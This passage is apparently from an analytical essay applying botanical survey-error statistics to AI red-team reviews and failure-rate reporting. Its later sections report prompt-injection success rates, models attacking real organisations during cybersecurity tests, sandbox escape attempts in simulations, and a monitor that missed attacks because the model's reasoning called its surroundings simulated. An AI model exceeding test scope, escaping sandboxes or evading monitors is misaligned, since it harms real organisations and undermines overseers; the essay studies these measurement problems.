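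Ecologists call such mismatches pseudoturnover, because they look as if species came or went between surveys. They calculate it by dividing the number of species that appear on only one of two lists by the combined length of both lists. If two botanists each record 20 species and share 16, pseudoturnover is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. Morrison (2016), in *Observer error in vegetation surveys*, reviewed 59 articles and found average values of 10 to 30%. When observers estimated how much of a plot each species covered, the spread of their estimates was often several times the average estimate for species with low cover, but only a quarter to a half of the average for species that covered most of the plot.

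Overlooking seems to cause far more of these mismatches than misidentification. In *Interobserver error in grassland vegetation surveys*, a study of a Kansas prairie, Morrison, Leis and DeBacker (2020) attributed pseudoturnover of 18.6% to overlooked plants and 1.4% to misidentified ones. When a second team resurveyed a plot, it chose a different cover class for 26% of the records. Over four years, 47% of the records changed class, so more than half of the apparent changes could have been due to the observers. Similarly, if an AI developer used new reviewers for each model, a failure's rating could change from "occasional" to "rare" just because the reviewers were different.

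Just as botanists can overlook a plant, transcript reviewers can overlook one bad action in a long record of ordinary work, like the records in Anthropic's padded test of its monitor. AI reviewers probably also disagree more about definitions than botanists do. A botanist can settle an argument about a species with a reference specimen, but there is no equivalent for "manipulation" or "reckless behaviour".

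Habitat maps may be a closer comparison, because habitat types merge into each other. *Inter-observer variation in habitat survey data* (Cherrill, 2015) reports that surveyors' species lists typically agree by 50 to 70%, while maps of the same site have agreed by 25 to 70%. In one study, seven surveyors mapped the vegetation of a single site, and pairs of surveyors agreed on an average of 34% of the area. The likely causes listed in the paper include unclear boundaries between categories and differences in the surveyors' skill and thoroughness.

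### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is nearly always high in a review of rare failures. The two reviewers who each flagged 20 of 10,000 transcripts, including 10 that both flagged, would produce this table.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 9,970 | 9,980 |
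| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The two reviewers gave the same answer on 9,980 of 10,000 transcripts, a raw agreement of 99.8%. Almost all of that agreement comes from transcripts in which neither saw a problem. Someone who flagged nothing would also agree with A on 9,980 transcripts, and could do so without reading any of them.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

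The expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each flagged the same number of items as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, each reviewer flags 0.2% of the transcripts. By chance, both would flag the same transcript with probability 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, and both would pass it with probability 0.998 × 0.998 = 0.996004. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.996008, which gives:

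kappa = (0.998 − 0.996008) ÷ (1 − 0.996008) ≈ 0.50

The person who flagged nothing would get a kappa of exactly 0, despite having the same raw agreement with A.

When failures are rare, kappa is almost the same as a simpler measure of overlap, the number of shared flags divided by the average length of the two lists. Here that is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. This overlap equals 100% minus pseudoturnover, so we can roughly compare the reviewers with the botanists. The average pseudoturnover of 10 to 30% in Morrison's review corresponds to an overlap of 70 to 90%. The two reviewers' overlap was considerably lower, even though their raw agreement was 99.8%.

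Kappa is hard to interpret for rare failures because it depends on how common the failures are as well as on how good the raters are. Two graders might each flag 90% of real failures and 1% of harmless transcripts, making their mistakes independently. If half of the transcripts contain a failure, their kappa is about 0.80. If only 20 in 10,000 do, their kappa is about 0.14, even though the graders are just as skilled and their raw agreement rises from 90% to 98%. Kappa falls because each grader now flags about 18 real failures and 100 harmless transcripts, and they seldom flag the same harmless ones.

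A kappa from a test set packed with failures therefore does not apply to ordinary traffic, and verbal labels for kappa such as "moderate" or "substantial" are unreliable when they ignore how common the failures were. Kappa is also sensitive to single transcripts when there are few flags. If two raters each flag 20 transcripts, one more shared flag raises kappa by about 0.05, so 7 shared flags would give 0.35 and 13 would give 0.65. The table itself is the most useful thing a review can publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from its four inner cells.

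### When one of the raters is a model

When a model does most of the reading, as in Anthropic's monitoring, its agreement with people matters. Anthropic's monitor flagged five of the seven real transcripts that staff had collected and already considered bad. This is 71% agreement on a small sample, but kappa can't be calculated because the sample included no transcripts that staff had judged harmless.

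Similarly, in botany, Morrison argues in *Nonsampling error in vegetation surveys* that the usual ways of measuring observer error are strongly biased against finding false positives, such as species that were listed but never in the plot. The natural assumption that the shorter of two differing lists missed something could be badly wrong in a review of rare failures, because even a grader who seldom raises a false alarm may flag more harmless transcripts than real failures.

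Finding the failures that a model grader missed is laborious, because people have to read transcripts that the grader passed. Suppose 10 failures remain among 9,980 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 500 would contain half a failure on average, so it would often contain none, and the reviewers might wrongly conclude that the grader had missed nothing. Running the same grader twice takes much less work, but the two runs can agree closely because they miss the same failures.

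Agreement between human reviewers gives a baseline for judging a model's ratings. If two careful reviewers share only half of their flags, a model that shares half of its flags with each of them is doing about as well as a third reviewer would. Without this baseline, the same result might look like a defect in the model, when the definition of a failure could equally be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

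### What training and written criteria improve

Training helps people recognise things more reliably than it helps them judge quantities. In *Training and intercalibration reduce observer-induced variability in forest vegetation surveys*, Cervellini, De Benedictis and colleagues tested botanists before and after training in an Italian forest. Four teams of two took part in 2023, and 15 botanists working alone in 2025. They surveyed a set of plots, spent a day discussing their difficulties and examining specimens of easily confused plants, then surveyed the same plots again.

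In both years, the botanists agreed better after the training about which species were present. Their agreement about abundance improved in 2023, but in 2025 it worsened on one of the two measures. The trainers had shown them charts with known percentages of cover, and the whole group had practised on a square metre of ground using butcher's broom, a common shrub there. Yet Cervellini and colleagues give butcher's broom as an example of an abundant species whose cover observers still found hard to estimate. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement in recognising species may have come from seeing the plots a second time.

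Divers have had similar results. In trials off Northern Ireland and Scotland, Moore, Bunker and colleagues (*Methodological trials*, 2015) found that training and practice improved consistency for some species, but only to a limited extent. Divers could be highly consistent for a few species that were easy to identify and stood out from their surroundings. Experienced divers still disagreed with each other, and individual divers gave different answers when they recorded the same square again.

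Written criteria with numbers do not remove the problem either, since the ACFOR teams in Ireland had both numerical thresholds and a shared protocol. Such criteria work best when they reduce the number of judgements, as the 20% threshold did in Wales. For the same reason, a fixed list of names would probably have helped the analysts in the photograph trial more than finer categories of abundance. A red-team review could similarly give its reviewers a short list of failures, each with a few example transcripts that count as that failure and a few that do not.

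Some transcripts will be doubtful under any definition. An extra opinion may not settle them, since Cherrill notes that it does not necessarily bring greater agreement about a habitat. Hurford instead recommends failing the doubtful cases. For example, if grass must cover less than 20% of the ground at a point and the surveyor has to stop and think about whether it does, the point fails, because the most damaging mistake is to call an unhealthy habitat healthy. Red-team reviewers could likewise count every doubtful transcript as a failure. This would raise the estimated rate, so they should also report how many of the failures were doubtful. Readers could then tell from "20 failures, 8 of them doubtful" that the count is between 12 and 20, which they could not tell from a rating of "rare".

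## Where do the category boundaries fall, and what is lost at the rare end?

Even when all reviewers choose the same word, that word covers a range of rates. On percentage scales, the lowest class is often by far the widest in relative terms. For example, the Hult-Sernander-Du Rietz scale for plant cover has five classes, with boundaries at 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. Four classes describe species that cover more than 6.25% of the ground, and the lowest class includes all scarcer species.

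On this scale, a failure in 1 of 100 uses of a model would be in the same lowest class as a failure in 1 of 10 million. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the first rate means a million failures a day and the second means ten. Failure rates of 20% and 30% would be in different classes, though hardly anyone would release a model that failed seriously at either rate. These boundaries suit botanists describing which species make up most of the vegetation, but nearly everything a red-team review looks for would be in the lowest class.

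A failure rate that is small per use can be large per person or per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm may be very unlikely in a particular interaction but much more likely in at least one interaction during the year. Someone who makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year. If each request has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, that person has a 52% chance of at least one failure that year (1 − 0.9999^7300).

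### Turning classes back into numbers

Researchers who record classes often need numbers later, so they replace each class with a typical value. Dengler and Dembicz (2023), in *Should we estimate plant cover in percent or on ordinal scales?*, used a simulation to measure how much error this adds. They created 121 virtual plant species with true covers from 0.001% to 92.7%, each 1.1 times the one before. Ten virtual observers of equal skill then estimated the cover of every species, with random errors.

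The simulation had 13 levels of precision. In ten of them, the standard deviation of an observer's estimates was a fixed share of the true cover, from 10% to 100%. The other three came from an experiment in which 24 graduate students judged the area of paper shapes and made relatively larger errors for smaller areas. Dengler and Dembicz used the students' errors as measured, halved, and increased by half.

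They compared the direct percentages with two ordinal scales, the Hult-Sernander-Du Rietz scale and a seven-class version of the widely used Braun-Blanquet scale. For each scale, they put the observer's estimate into a class, then replaced the class with its standard value. For example, an estimate of 26% falls in the Braun-Blanquet class for 25–50%, which becomes 37.5%. The table shows the average relative error for direct percentages and for the Braun-Blanquet scale at three levels of precision.

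| True covers included | 10% variation: direct | 10% variation: classes | 100% variation: direct | 100% variation: classes | Students' errors: direct | Students' errors: classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.8% | 901.5% | 72.5% | 932.1% | 537.3% | 1,720.4% |
| Over 0.1% | 8.0% | 66.2% | 69.9% | 96.3% | 70.5% | 109.3% |
| Over 1% | 7.8% | 48.1% | 69.0% | 87.6% | 32.3% | 60.2% |
| Over 10% | 8.3% | 19.5% | 60.7% | 56.9% | 13.0% | 20.9% |

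About 860 of the 901.5 percentage points of average error come from the 49 species with true covers below 0.1%. These species fall in the lowest class, which includes every cover up to 0.1%, and Dengler and Dembicz converted them all to that upper limit. The scarcest species covered 0.001% of the ground, so its converted value was 100 times too high. This error of 9,900% adds 82 percentage points to the average over 121 species.

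The result therefore depends on the substitute value and on the range of species in the simulation. If the substitute had been 0.05%, the middle of the class, the average error would have been about 450%. But no single value can be close to every cover in a class where some species are nearly a hundred times as common as others.

Anthropic's ceilings create the same problem. If a failure happens once in 10 million completions, a reader who takes "less than 0.01%" to mean 0.01% will overestimate its rate a thousandfold, although this at least errs on the side of caution.

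Measuring errors in percentage points makes the problem look much smaller. For the observers with 10% variation, the average error over all covers rose only from about 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, because species with less than 0.1% cover can hardly affect this average. But an AI failure that occurs in 0.1% of 100 million uses still occurs in 100,000 uses.

Dengler and Dembicz consider the case with the students' errors and plant cover above 1% the most realistic. In that case, the Braun-Blanquet scale nearly doubled the average relative error, from 32.3% to 60.2%. The Hult-Sernander-Du Rietz scale raised it only to 44.1%, probably because most of its classes span a factor of two, while one Braun-Blanquet class runs from 5% to 25%.

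Estimating a percentage directly doesn't solve the problem at the rare end. If the students' pattern of errors continues down to 0.001% cover, direct estimates have an average error of 537% even before they are grouped into classes. A reviewer who replaced "rare" with a guessed percentage could be wrong by a similar amount.

### Coarse classes and false precision

Using classes did not increase the error when the observers were very imprecise and the species were common. For covers above 10% and observers with 100% variation, the average error was 56.9% with the Braun-Blanquet scale and 60.7% with direct percentages, probably because the substitute values make extreme guesses less extreme. An estimate of 100%, for example, becomes 87.5%. Dengler and Dembicz call such settings unrealistic. Even for these observers, the scale greatly increased the error once the simulation included scarce species.

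Another argument for coarse classes is that finer ones imply more accuracy than the observer has. When 16 people estimated the cover of artificial patterns on a computer screen, their errors were smallest with ten equal classes. Finer classes made the estimates worse, apparently because people mentally divide the range into ten steps, or twenty at most.

Dengler and Dembicz reply that supporters of coarse classes often mistake agreement for accuracy. If a plant covers 26% of a plot, one observer may write 25% and another 27%, each off by only one percentage point. If both choose the 25–50% class, they agree perfectly, but the analysis uses the class midpoint of 37.5%, which is 11.5 points too high. Having more classes makes observers somewhat more likely to pick the wrong one, but it reduces the error caused by class width.

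For AI failures, a count avoids much of this trade-off. If a reviewer finds 2 failures in 300 transcripts, "0.67%" looks more precise than the evidence allows, and "rare" leaves out most of the evidence. "2 in 300" gives the same rate as the percentage and also shows how little evidence there is.

### A tenfold scale for failure rates

Scales with tenfold steps separate rare events much better than percentage scales. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, uses tenfold steps for drug side effects. In its templates, "very common" means at least 1 in 10, "rare" means at least 1 in 10,000 but less than 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" means less than 1 in 10,000. A "not known" category covers side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data.

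*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a longer scale, with eight tenfold levels down to 1 in 100 million. It gives everyday examples, but some are misplaced. It puts a straight flush on the initial deal in poker between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the chance with five cards is about 1 in 65,000. Even people who design such scales can misjudge rare events, so reviewers should calculate a rate before they choose a class.

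A scale for failure rates could have boundaries from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million, and a rate exactly on a boundary would go into the more frequent class.

| Class | Failure rate per use | Failures a day at 100 million uses | EMA's word at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 or more | 10 million or more | very common |
| B | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 million to 10 million | common |
| C | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million | uncommon |
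| D | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | rare |
| E | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | very rare |
| F | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100 to 1,000 | very rare |
| G | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 10 to 100 | very rare |
| H | under 1 in 10 million | under 10 | very rare |

A failure that occurs in 1 of 100 uses now falls in class B, and one that occurs in 1 of 10 million uses falls in class G, five classes away. Reviewers would still need to use words like "rare" carefully, because the EMA bases its frequencies on patients in trials, while Anthropic counts completions. Most of the rates that Anthropic calls "rare" would be "very rare" for a drug.

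Classes that each span a tenfold range still separate some similar rates and combine some very different ones. A failure rate of 1 in 9,900 belongs to class D and a rate of 1 in 10,100 to class E. At 100 million uses a day, the first rate produces about 10,100 failures and the second about 9,900, a difference of 2%. A rate of 1 in 1,100 is also in class D but produces about 90,900 failures a day, nine times as many as 1 in 9,900.

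Near a boundary, chance alone can change the rating. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and testers make 100,000 attempts. They have about a 54% chance of seeing ten or more failures, which would put the model in class D. Fewer failures would put it in a lower class. Two such tests of the same model would fall on different sides of the boundary about half the time. But an update that doubled the failure rate from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,000 would not change the rating, because both rates are in class D.

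When a class has two limits, the possible error is limited too. A reader who replaces class D with its logarithmic midpoint, about 1 in 3,160, will be wrong by a factor of at most 3.2. The same is true of classes B to G, but not of class H, which has no lower limit.

### Why category codes should not be averaged

Podani (2006), in *Braun-Blanquet's legacy and data analysis in vegetation science*, argues that sums, differences and ratios of numeric class codes have no meaning, since the steps between codes may be unequal. Databases often store classes as such codes, which tempts people to average them.

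Although the steps on the tenfold scale are regular, averaging the classes can still put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a database stores class A as 7, B as 6 and so on down to H as 0, and reviewers rate two models on two equally common kinds of task. One model is in class D for both kinds, so its average is 4. The other is in class B for one kind and class G for the other, so its average is 3.5. The second model has the lower average but fails more often. It fails in at least 1 in 100 tasks of one kind, which is at least 0.5% of all tasks, while the first model fails in at most 0.1%.

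Some ecologists defend numerical codes. Van der Maarel's reply to Podani, *Transformation of cover-abundance values for appropriate numerical treatment*, proposed nine codes in which each step roughly doubles the cover. Averaging these codes corresponds to averaging the logarithms of cover, so the result has a definite meaning. In *Does ordinal cover estimation offer reliable quality data structures*, Ricotta and Feoli tested cover classes on three sets of vegetation data from Tuscany and found that the classes preserved the differences between plots reasonably well.

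These defences concern comparisons of vegetation, where it can help to stop the most common species from outweighing all the others. But a developer who wants the total number of failures has to give the most frequent ones their full weight.

The same problem arises when AI models score other models' answers, for example from 1 to 10. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for treating such scores as evenly spaced. More data can't correct the resulting bias, because it only narrows the uncertainty around the biased estimate.

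### Treating a rating as an interval

Choosing better substitute values for the classes removes some of the error. *Species abundance distributions should underpin ordinal cover‐abundance transformations* (McNellie et al., 2019) found that the usual substitutes tend to overestimate plant cover because the values within a class are skewed. But any single substitute ignores the spread within the class.

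A statistical model can instead treat each rating as an interval that contains the true value. Pescott, Jitlal and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of models for interval-censored plant cover data*, describe models of this kind. They assume that the true covers follow a normal distribution after a logit transformation, which replaces a proportion p with log(p ÷ (1 − p)). For rare failures, this is almost the same as taking the logarithm of the rate. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rating is the area of the distribution between the class limits:

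P(rating) = Φ((U − μ) ÷ σ) − Φ((L − μ) ÷ σ)

Here L and U are the transformed lower and upper limits, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A computer then searches for the μ and σ that make the observed ratings most probable.

Suppose reviewers rate a model's failures on 100 equally common kinds of task, and put 2 kinds in class B, 14 in C, 34 in D, 34 in E, 14 in F and 2 in G. A normal distribution for the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, with μ = −4 and σ = 1, fits these ratings closely. The median kind of task therefore has a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, but the average rate is about 1 in 700, and roughly 90% of failures come from the 16 kinds in classes B and C. The category codes average 3.5, which corresponds to the boundary between D and E, or 1 in 10,000. A prediction of the number of failures based on that average would be too low by a factor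 of 14.

The estimate of 1 in 700 depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, especially at the frequent end, where there are only two ratings. Without that assumption, the class limits show only that the average is between about 1 in 2,650 and 1 in 265.

Intervals also let a model combine different kinds of record. Pescott and colleagues note that the same model can use exact percentages, ratings from different scales and records of presence or absence. A system card's "less than 0.01%" could enter such a model as an interval from 0 to 0.01%, alongside exact rates from other tests, provided all the rates used the same denominator.

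Pescott and colleagues simulated a plant monitoring scheme under 48 scenarios to test how well different models detect declines. Replacing classes with their midpoints worked about as well as an ordinal model that used only the order of the classes. An interval model detected declines more often, but probably because it ignored differences in trend between sites and so understated the uncertainty. For declines of 75% or 90%, all three methods typically had an 80% chance of detection within five years, so using midpoints can be adequate when the change is large.

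All of these models assume that the observers chose the correct class. The Irish shore surveys showed that observers often choose the wrong one, in which case the true value may lie outside the interval.

With enough data, ratings can still reveal trends that presence-absence records would miss. *Trends in plant cover derived from vegetation-plot data* describes 10,000 fixed plots in the Netherlands, which surveyors visited every four years from 1999 to 2022. A model that combined presence with ordinal cover classes gave evidence of a trend in cover for 318 of 721 species. Of these, 64 showed no detectable trend in the number of plots they occurred in.

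### Comparing ratings over time

Interval models need numerical class limits, so they can't be used for words like those in the Dorset notes. Proportional-odds regression needs only the order of the classes. It estimates how the odds of exceeding each class boundary change between two periods:

log(odds of a rating above boundary k) = β × period − αₖ

Each boundary has its own αₖ, so the classes need not be evenly spaced, but the change, β, is the same for every boundary. For example, if 20% of ratings were above "rare" in the first period and 5% were above "occasional", doubling the odds of exceeding each boundary would raise these shares to 33% and 9.5%. The model can show that failures became more common, but it can't estimate their rate unless the classes have numerical limits.

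Burrows, Brook and Twigg (2025), in *Marine Biodiversity and Climate Change (MarClim)*, compared ratings of species on Scottish seashores from 2014–2015 with ratings from 2020–2022. They used a version of the SACFOR abundance scale with an extra class for extremely abundant species. Subtracting one rating from the other is unreliable at the ends of the scale, because a species in the top class can't rise and one rated rare can't fall except by disappearing.

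The ratings at the rare end were very unstable. Of 214 "rare" ratings in the first period, only 9 were the same in the second. In 77 cases the species had a higher rating, and in 128 the surveyors didn't find it. By comparison, a third of the 930 "superabundant" ratings stayed the same. Burrows and colleagues suggest that many of the apparent losses occurred because rare species are close to the limit of what a typical 45-minute survey can detect. Similarly, if a "rare" failure is missing from the next system card, the developer has not necessarily fixed it.

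The regression measured change independently of how common a species was, so Burrows and colleagues could compare scarce species with widespread ones. They found significant changes in only five species, and the overall pattern was very similar to that from simple differences in rating. They left out species found at 20 or fewer sites, so the method gave no estimate for the species with the fewest records.

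Researchers have applied related models to AI judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge's score as a band on a hidden scale of quality and estimates the boundaries separately for each version of a prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with a typo. If the boundaries move when only the wording changes, the judge is unreliable. Katoch and colleagues add a term for each judge's severity. In a red-team review, a similar term could adjust for a reviewer who writes "occasional" where others write "rare", if the reviewers rate some of the same material.

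No such adjustment can recover a rate from the lowest class alone. If reviewers put every kind of task in class H, the ratings are equally consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 20 million and a rate of 1 in 20 billion.

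## Does a red-team review show how often a failure happens in use?

A red-team review usually cannot show how often a failure happens in use, because the testers go looking for failures. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts and gets 50 failures, a hit rate of 5%. If the testers had dropped the prompts that produced no failures and written variations on the ones that did, they might have got 300 failures from the same model. A less persistent team might have got three. The hit rate reflects the testers' skill, effort and choice of prompts as well as the model's behaviour, and so does a rating such as "occasional" based on what they saw.

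To estimate the rate in use, someone has to know the deployment distribution, which is the mix of requests and settings that a model meets in real use. The failure rate in use is an average over the situations in that mix, weighted by how common each one is:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

The overall rate in a red-team review is a similar average, but the testers choose the share of each kind of task. For example, a model might leak a password in 10% of tasks that involve a hostile web page and in 0.001% of all other tasks. If half of the testers' tasks involve a hostile page, they will measure a rate of about 5%. If only one real task in 10,000 does, the rate in use is about 0.002%, which is 2,500 times lower. If testers publish the two rates separately, a company that knows how often its own tasks involve hostile pages can estimate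 how often the model will leak a password in its own use.

Deliberate searching is much better than random sampling at finding rare things. Suppose the Somerset field with the two bee orchids covers one hectare, and the botanists had recorded only the plants in 20 randomly placed one-metre-square quadrats. The quadrats would cover 0.2% of the field, so the chance of including either orchid would be about 0.4%. Botanists who walk the whole field and look hardest where orchids are likely to grow have a far better chance, although their walk gives no estimate of orchids per square metre. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a similar reason to keep red-teaming. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million, but a tester who suspects it exists might provoke it in an afternoon.

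### Fifteen successful attacks in one scenario

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection show how much the denominator matters. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material, such as a web page or email, that a model reads during a task. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. A similar test for programming tasks had 40 scenarios, also with 200 attempts each. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

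| | Computer use | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,800 | 8,000 |
| Successful attempts | about 15 (0.54%) | about 45 (0.56%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 1 of 14 (7%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Success rate within those scenarios | about 7.5% | about 1.7% |

The two success rates per attempt are almost identical, but the successes were spread very differently across scenarios. In computer use, they all came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded. A plant recorder would call this "rare, locally frequent". In programming, they came from a third of the scenarios. A developer might be able to fix the computer-use problem by studying one scenario, but would need a more general fix for programming.

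The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds is hard to compare between tests, because it depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. If each attempt in a scenario has a 1.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 97% with 200 attempts but 16% with ten. In a third test, on web browsing, Anthropic allowed ten attempts per scenario, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios (9%). That share would probably have been higher with 200 attempts.

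The kind of task can change which model looks safer. On the programming test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, slightly less often than attacks on Opus 5. On the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 3.7% on Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browsing attack on either model succeeded.

Successful attacks also tend to cluster in certain scenarios on a benchmark that Anthropic ran with attacks from a public red-teaming competition. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15). The measured figure was 20%, which suggests that some scenarios were repeatedly vulnerable and others resisted nearly every attack.

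Red-team organisers choose attacks that are likely to work. The competition benchmark contains 1,130 attacks selected because they transferred well from one model to another, and Anthropic chose its browsing environments so that the model would always see the attack. In the programming and computer-use tests, the attacker could practise on the same scenarios that Anthropic later used for scoring. Anthropic calls these conditions "deliberately permissive", since real attackers seldom know the details of their target and risk being detected each time they try again.

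These choices make sense for finding weaknesses, but they leave out how often a model encounters an attack. If one computer task in 1,000 contained an attack and 0.54% of those attacks succeeded, about one task in 185,000 would contain a successful attack. With the same test results, if only one task in a million contained an attack, the figure would be about one in 185 million.

### How far the conditions change the rate

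In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident while testing Mythos 5. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve protected data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models internet access in such tests and switches off some of their safeguards to see what they are capable of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

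Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions coming from Mythos 5. At least one such action occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, about 1% of the other six models' runs and 8% of all runs. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to break into a network.

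The contrast is even greater for the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, with one known incident for every 47,000. Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in simulated scenarios to see how often its models would misbehave. One scenario copied an attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table shows the share of runs in which the models misbehaved.

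| Simulated scenario | Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag is reachable only by breaking the rules of the exercise | Severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% | 27% |
| Ordinary technical work that is impossible inside the sandbox | Attempt to escape | 59% | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack | Attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

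For Mythos 5, the rate ranges from 0% to 82%, depending on the scenario. The ranking of the models also changes between scenarios. Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, was much less likely than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action in the first scenario but more likely to try to escape in the second.

The 82% for Mythos 5 in the first row comes from a simulation in which Anthropic gave one model at a time a task with no permitted solution, and an automated auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to attack somebody whenever it has internet access. By contrast, the 141,000 transcripts in the scans came from several models and many exercises, and most of those exercises probably had a solution within the rules. The definitions of failure also differ, since the simulation counted faking an identity or deceiving a person as severely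 harmful even if the model never broke into a system.

Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in real use, so the 82% from the simulation can't be converted into a real-world rate. If the conditions arose in one session in 100,000, and Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the simulation, they would lead to a severely harmful action in about one session in 122,000. If they arose in one session in 100, they would lead to one in about one session in 122.

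Adding a single sentence to what a model sees can change how often it fails. In one of the real incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name closely resembled that of the fictional target. Anthropic later reran the model from points in that transcript, editing what it could see. With the original text, Opus 4.7 took some action against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%. An explicit note to the same effect in the user's instructions reduced it to zero, so a red-team review that always included such a note would have found no failure.

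A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would in use. Testers usually worry that it will behave better, which would make the measured failure rate too low, but the rate could also be too high. In every run of the simulated capture-the-flag exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness of the simulation raised the rate, because the models were right that the exercise was simulated.

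A single incident can also give a false impression of how a model usually behaves. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it stopped in only about 5% of runs.

### What the search for incidents could miss

The number of failures in a review also depends on the detection probability, the chance that the review notices a failure that is present in the material. A failure can escape in two ways, because the reviewers never search the transcript or because they search it and do not recognise the problem:

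detection probability = share of failures in the searched material × share of those recognised

Anthropic's original scan had the first of these problems. AI agents chose which transcripts to search and overlooked the set containing the fourth incident. The incident dated from January, but staff didn't discover the omission until August, when they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. The original scan therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents, since others may remain undiscovered.

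The rate also depends on how an incident is defined. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same exercise, and Anthropic counted these as one incident, so its first three incidents comprised six runs. Counting runs instead would double the rate in the first scan from one in 47,000 transcripts to about one in 23,500. Incidents are probably the better unit for estimating how many organisations were harmed, and runs for estimating how often the model misbehaved.

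Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents again, which is some evidence of how reliably it detects them. If the search had only a 50% chance of detecting each incident, it would have found all four just 6% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would have found all four 41% of the time, so a search that misses one incident in five could easily have produced this result. Finding these four was also easier than finding unknown cases, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

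A monitor can read the transcript of a failure and still not flag it. Anthropic tested whether one of its regular monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, would have caught three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of the actions by Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers worldwide use. It would probably have missed that incident. The monitor treated Mythos 5's actions as permitted because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

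The incident that worried Anthropic most was thus the one its monitor was least likely to catch. This makes it unreliable to correct a reported rate by dividing it by the share of failures the monitor catches. Suppose a model has ten open failures and ten disguised ones, and a monitor catches 90% of the open failures and 1% of the disguised ones. The monitor will find about nine failures. Reviewers who had tested the monitor only on open failures would divide by 0.9 and conclude that there were ten failures, when there were twenty.

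A separate detection method can reveal such gaps. AISI learned of its own incident when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. This monitoring does not depend on what a model writes about its intentions.

Testers can also miss a failure because they never create the conditions for it. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated anything as severe as the incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If a failure is missing from a red-team report, that is evidence only about the kinds of situation the testers tried. Similarly, BSBI accepts a record of a plant's absence only if it states the area searched.

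### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get much closer to the rate in use by testing a new model on a random sample of real user requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with a five-step method called Deployment Simulation.

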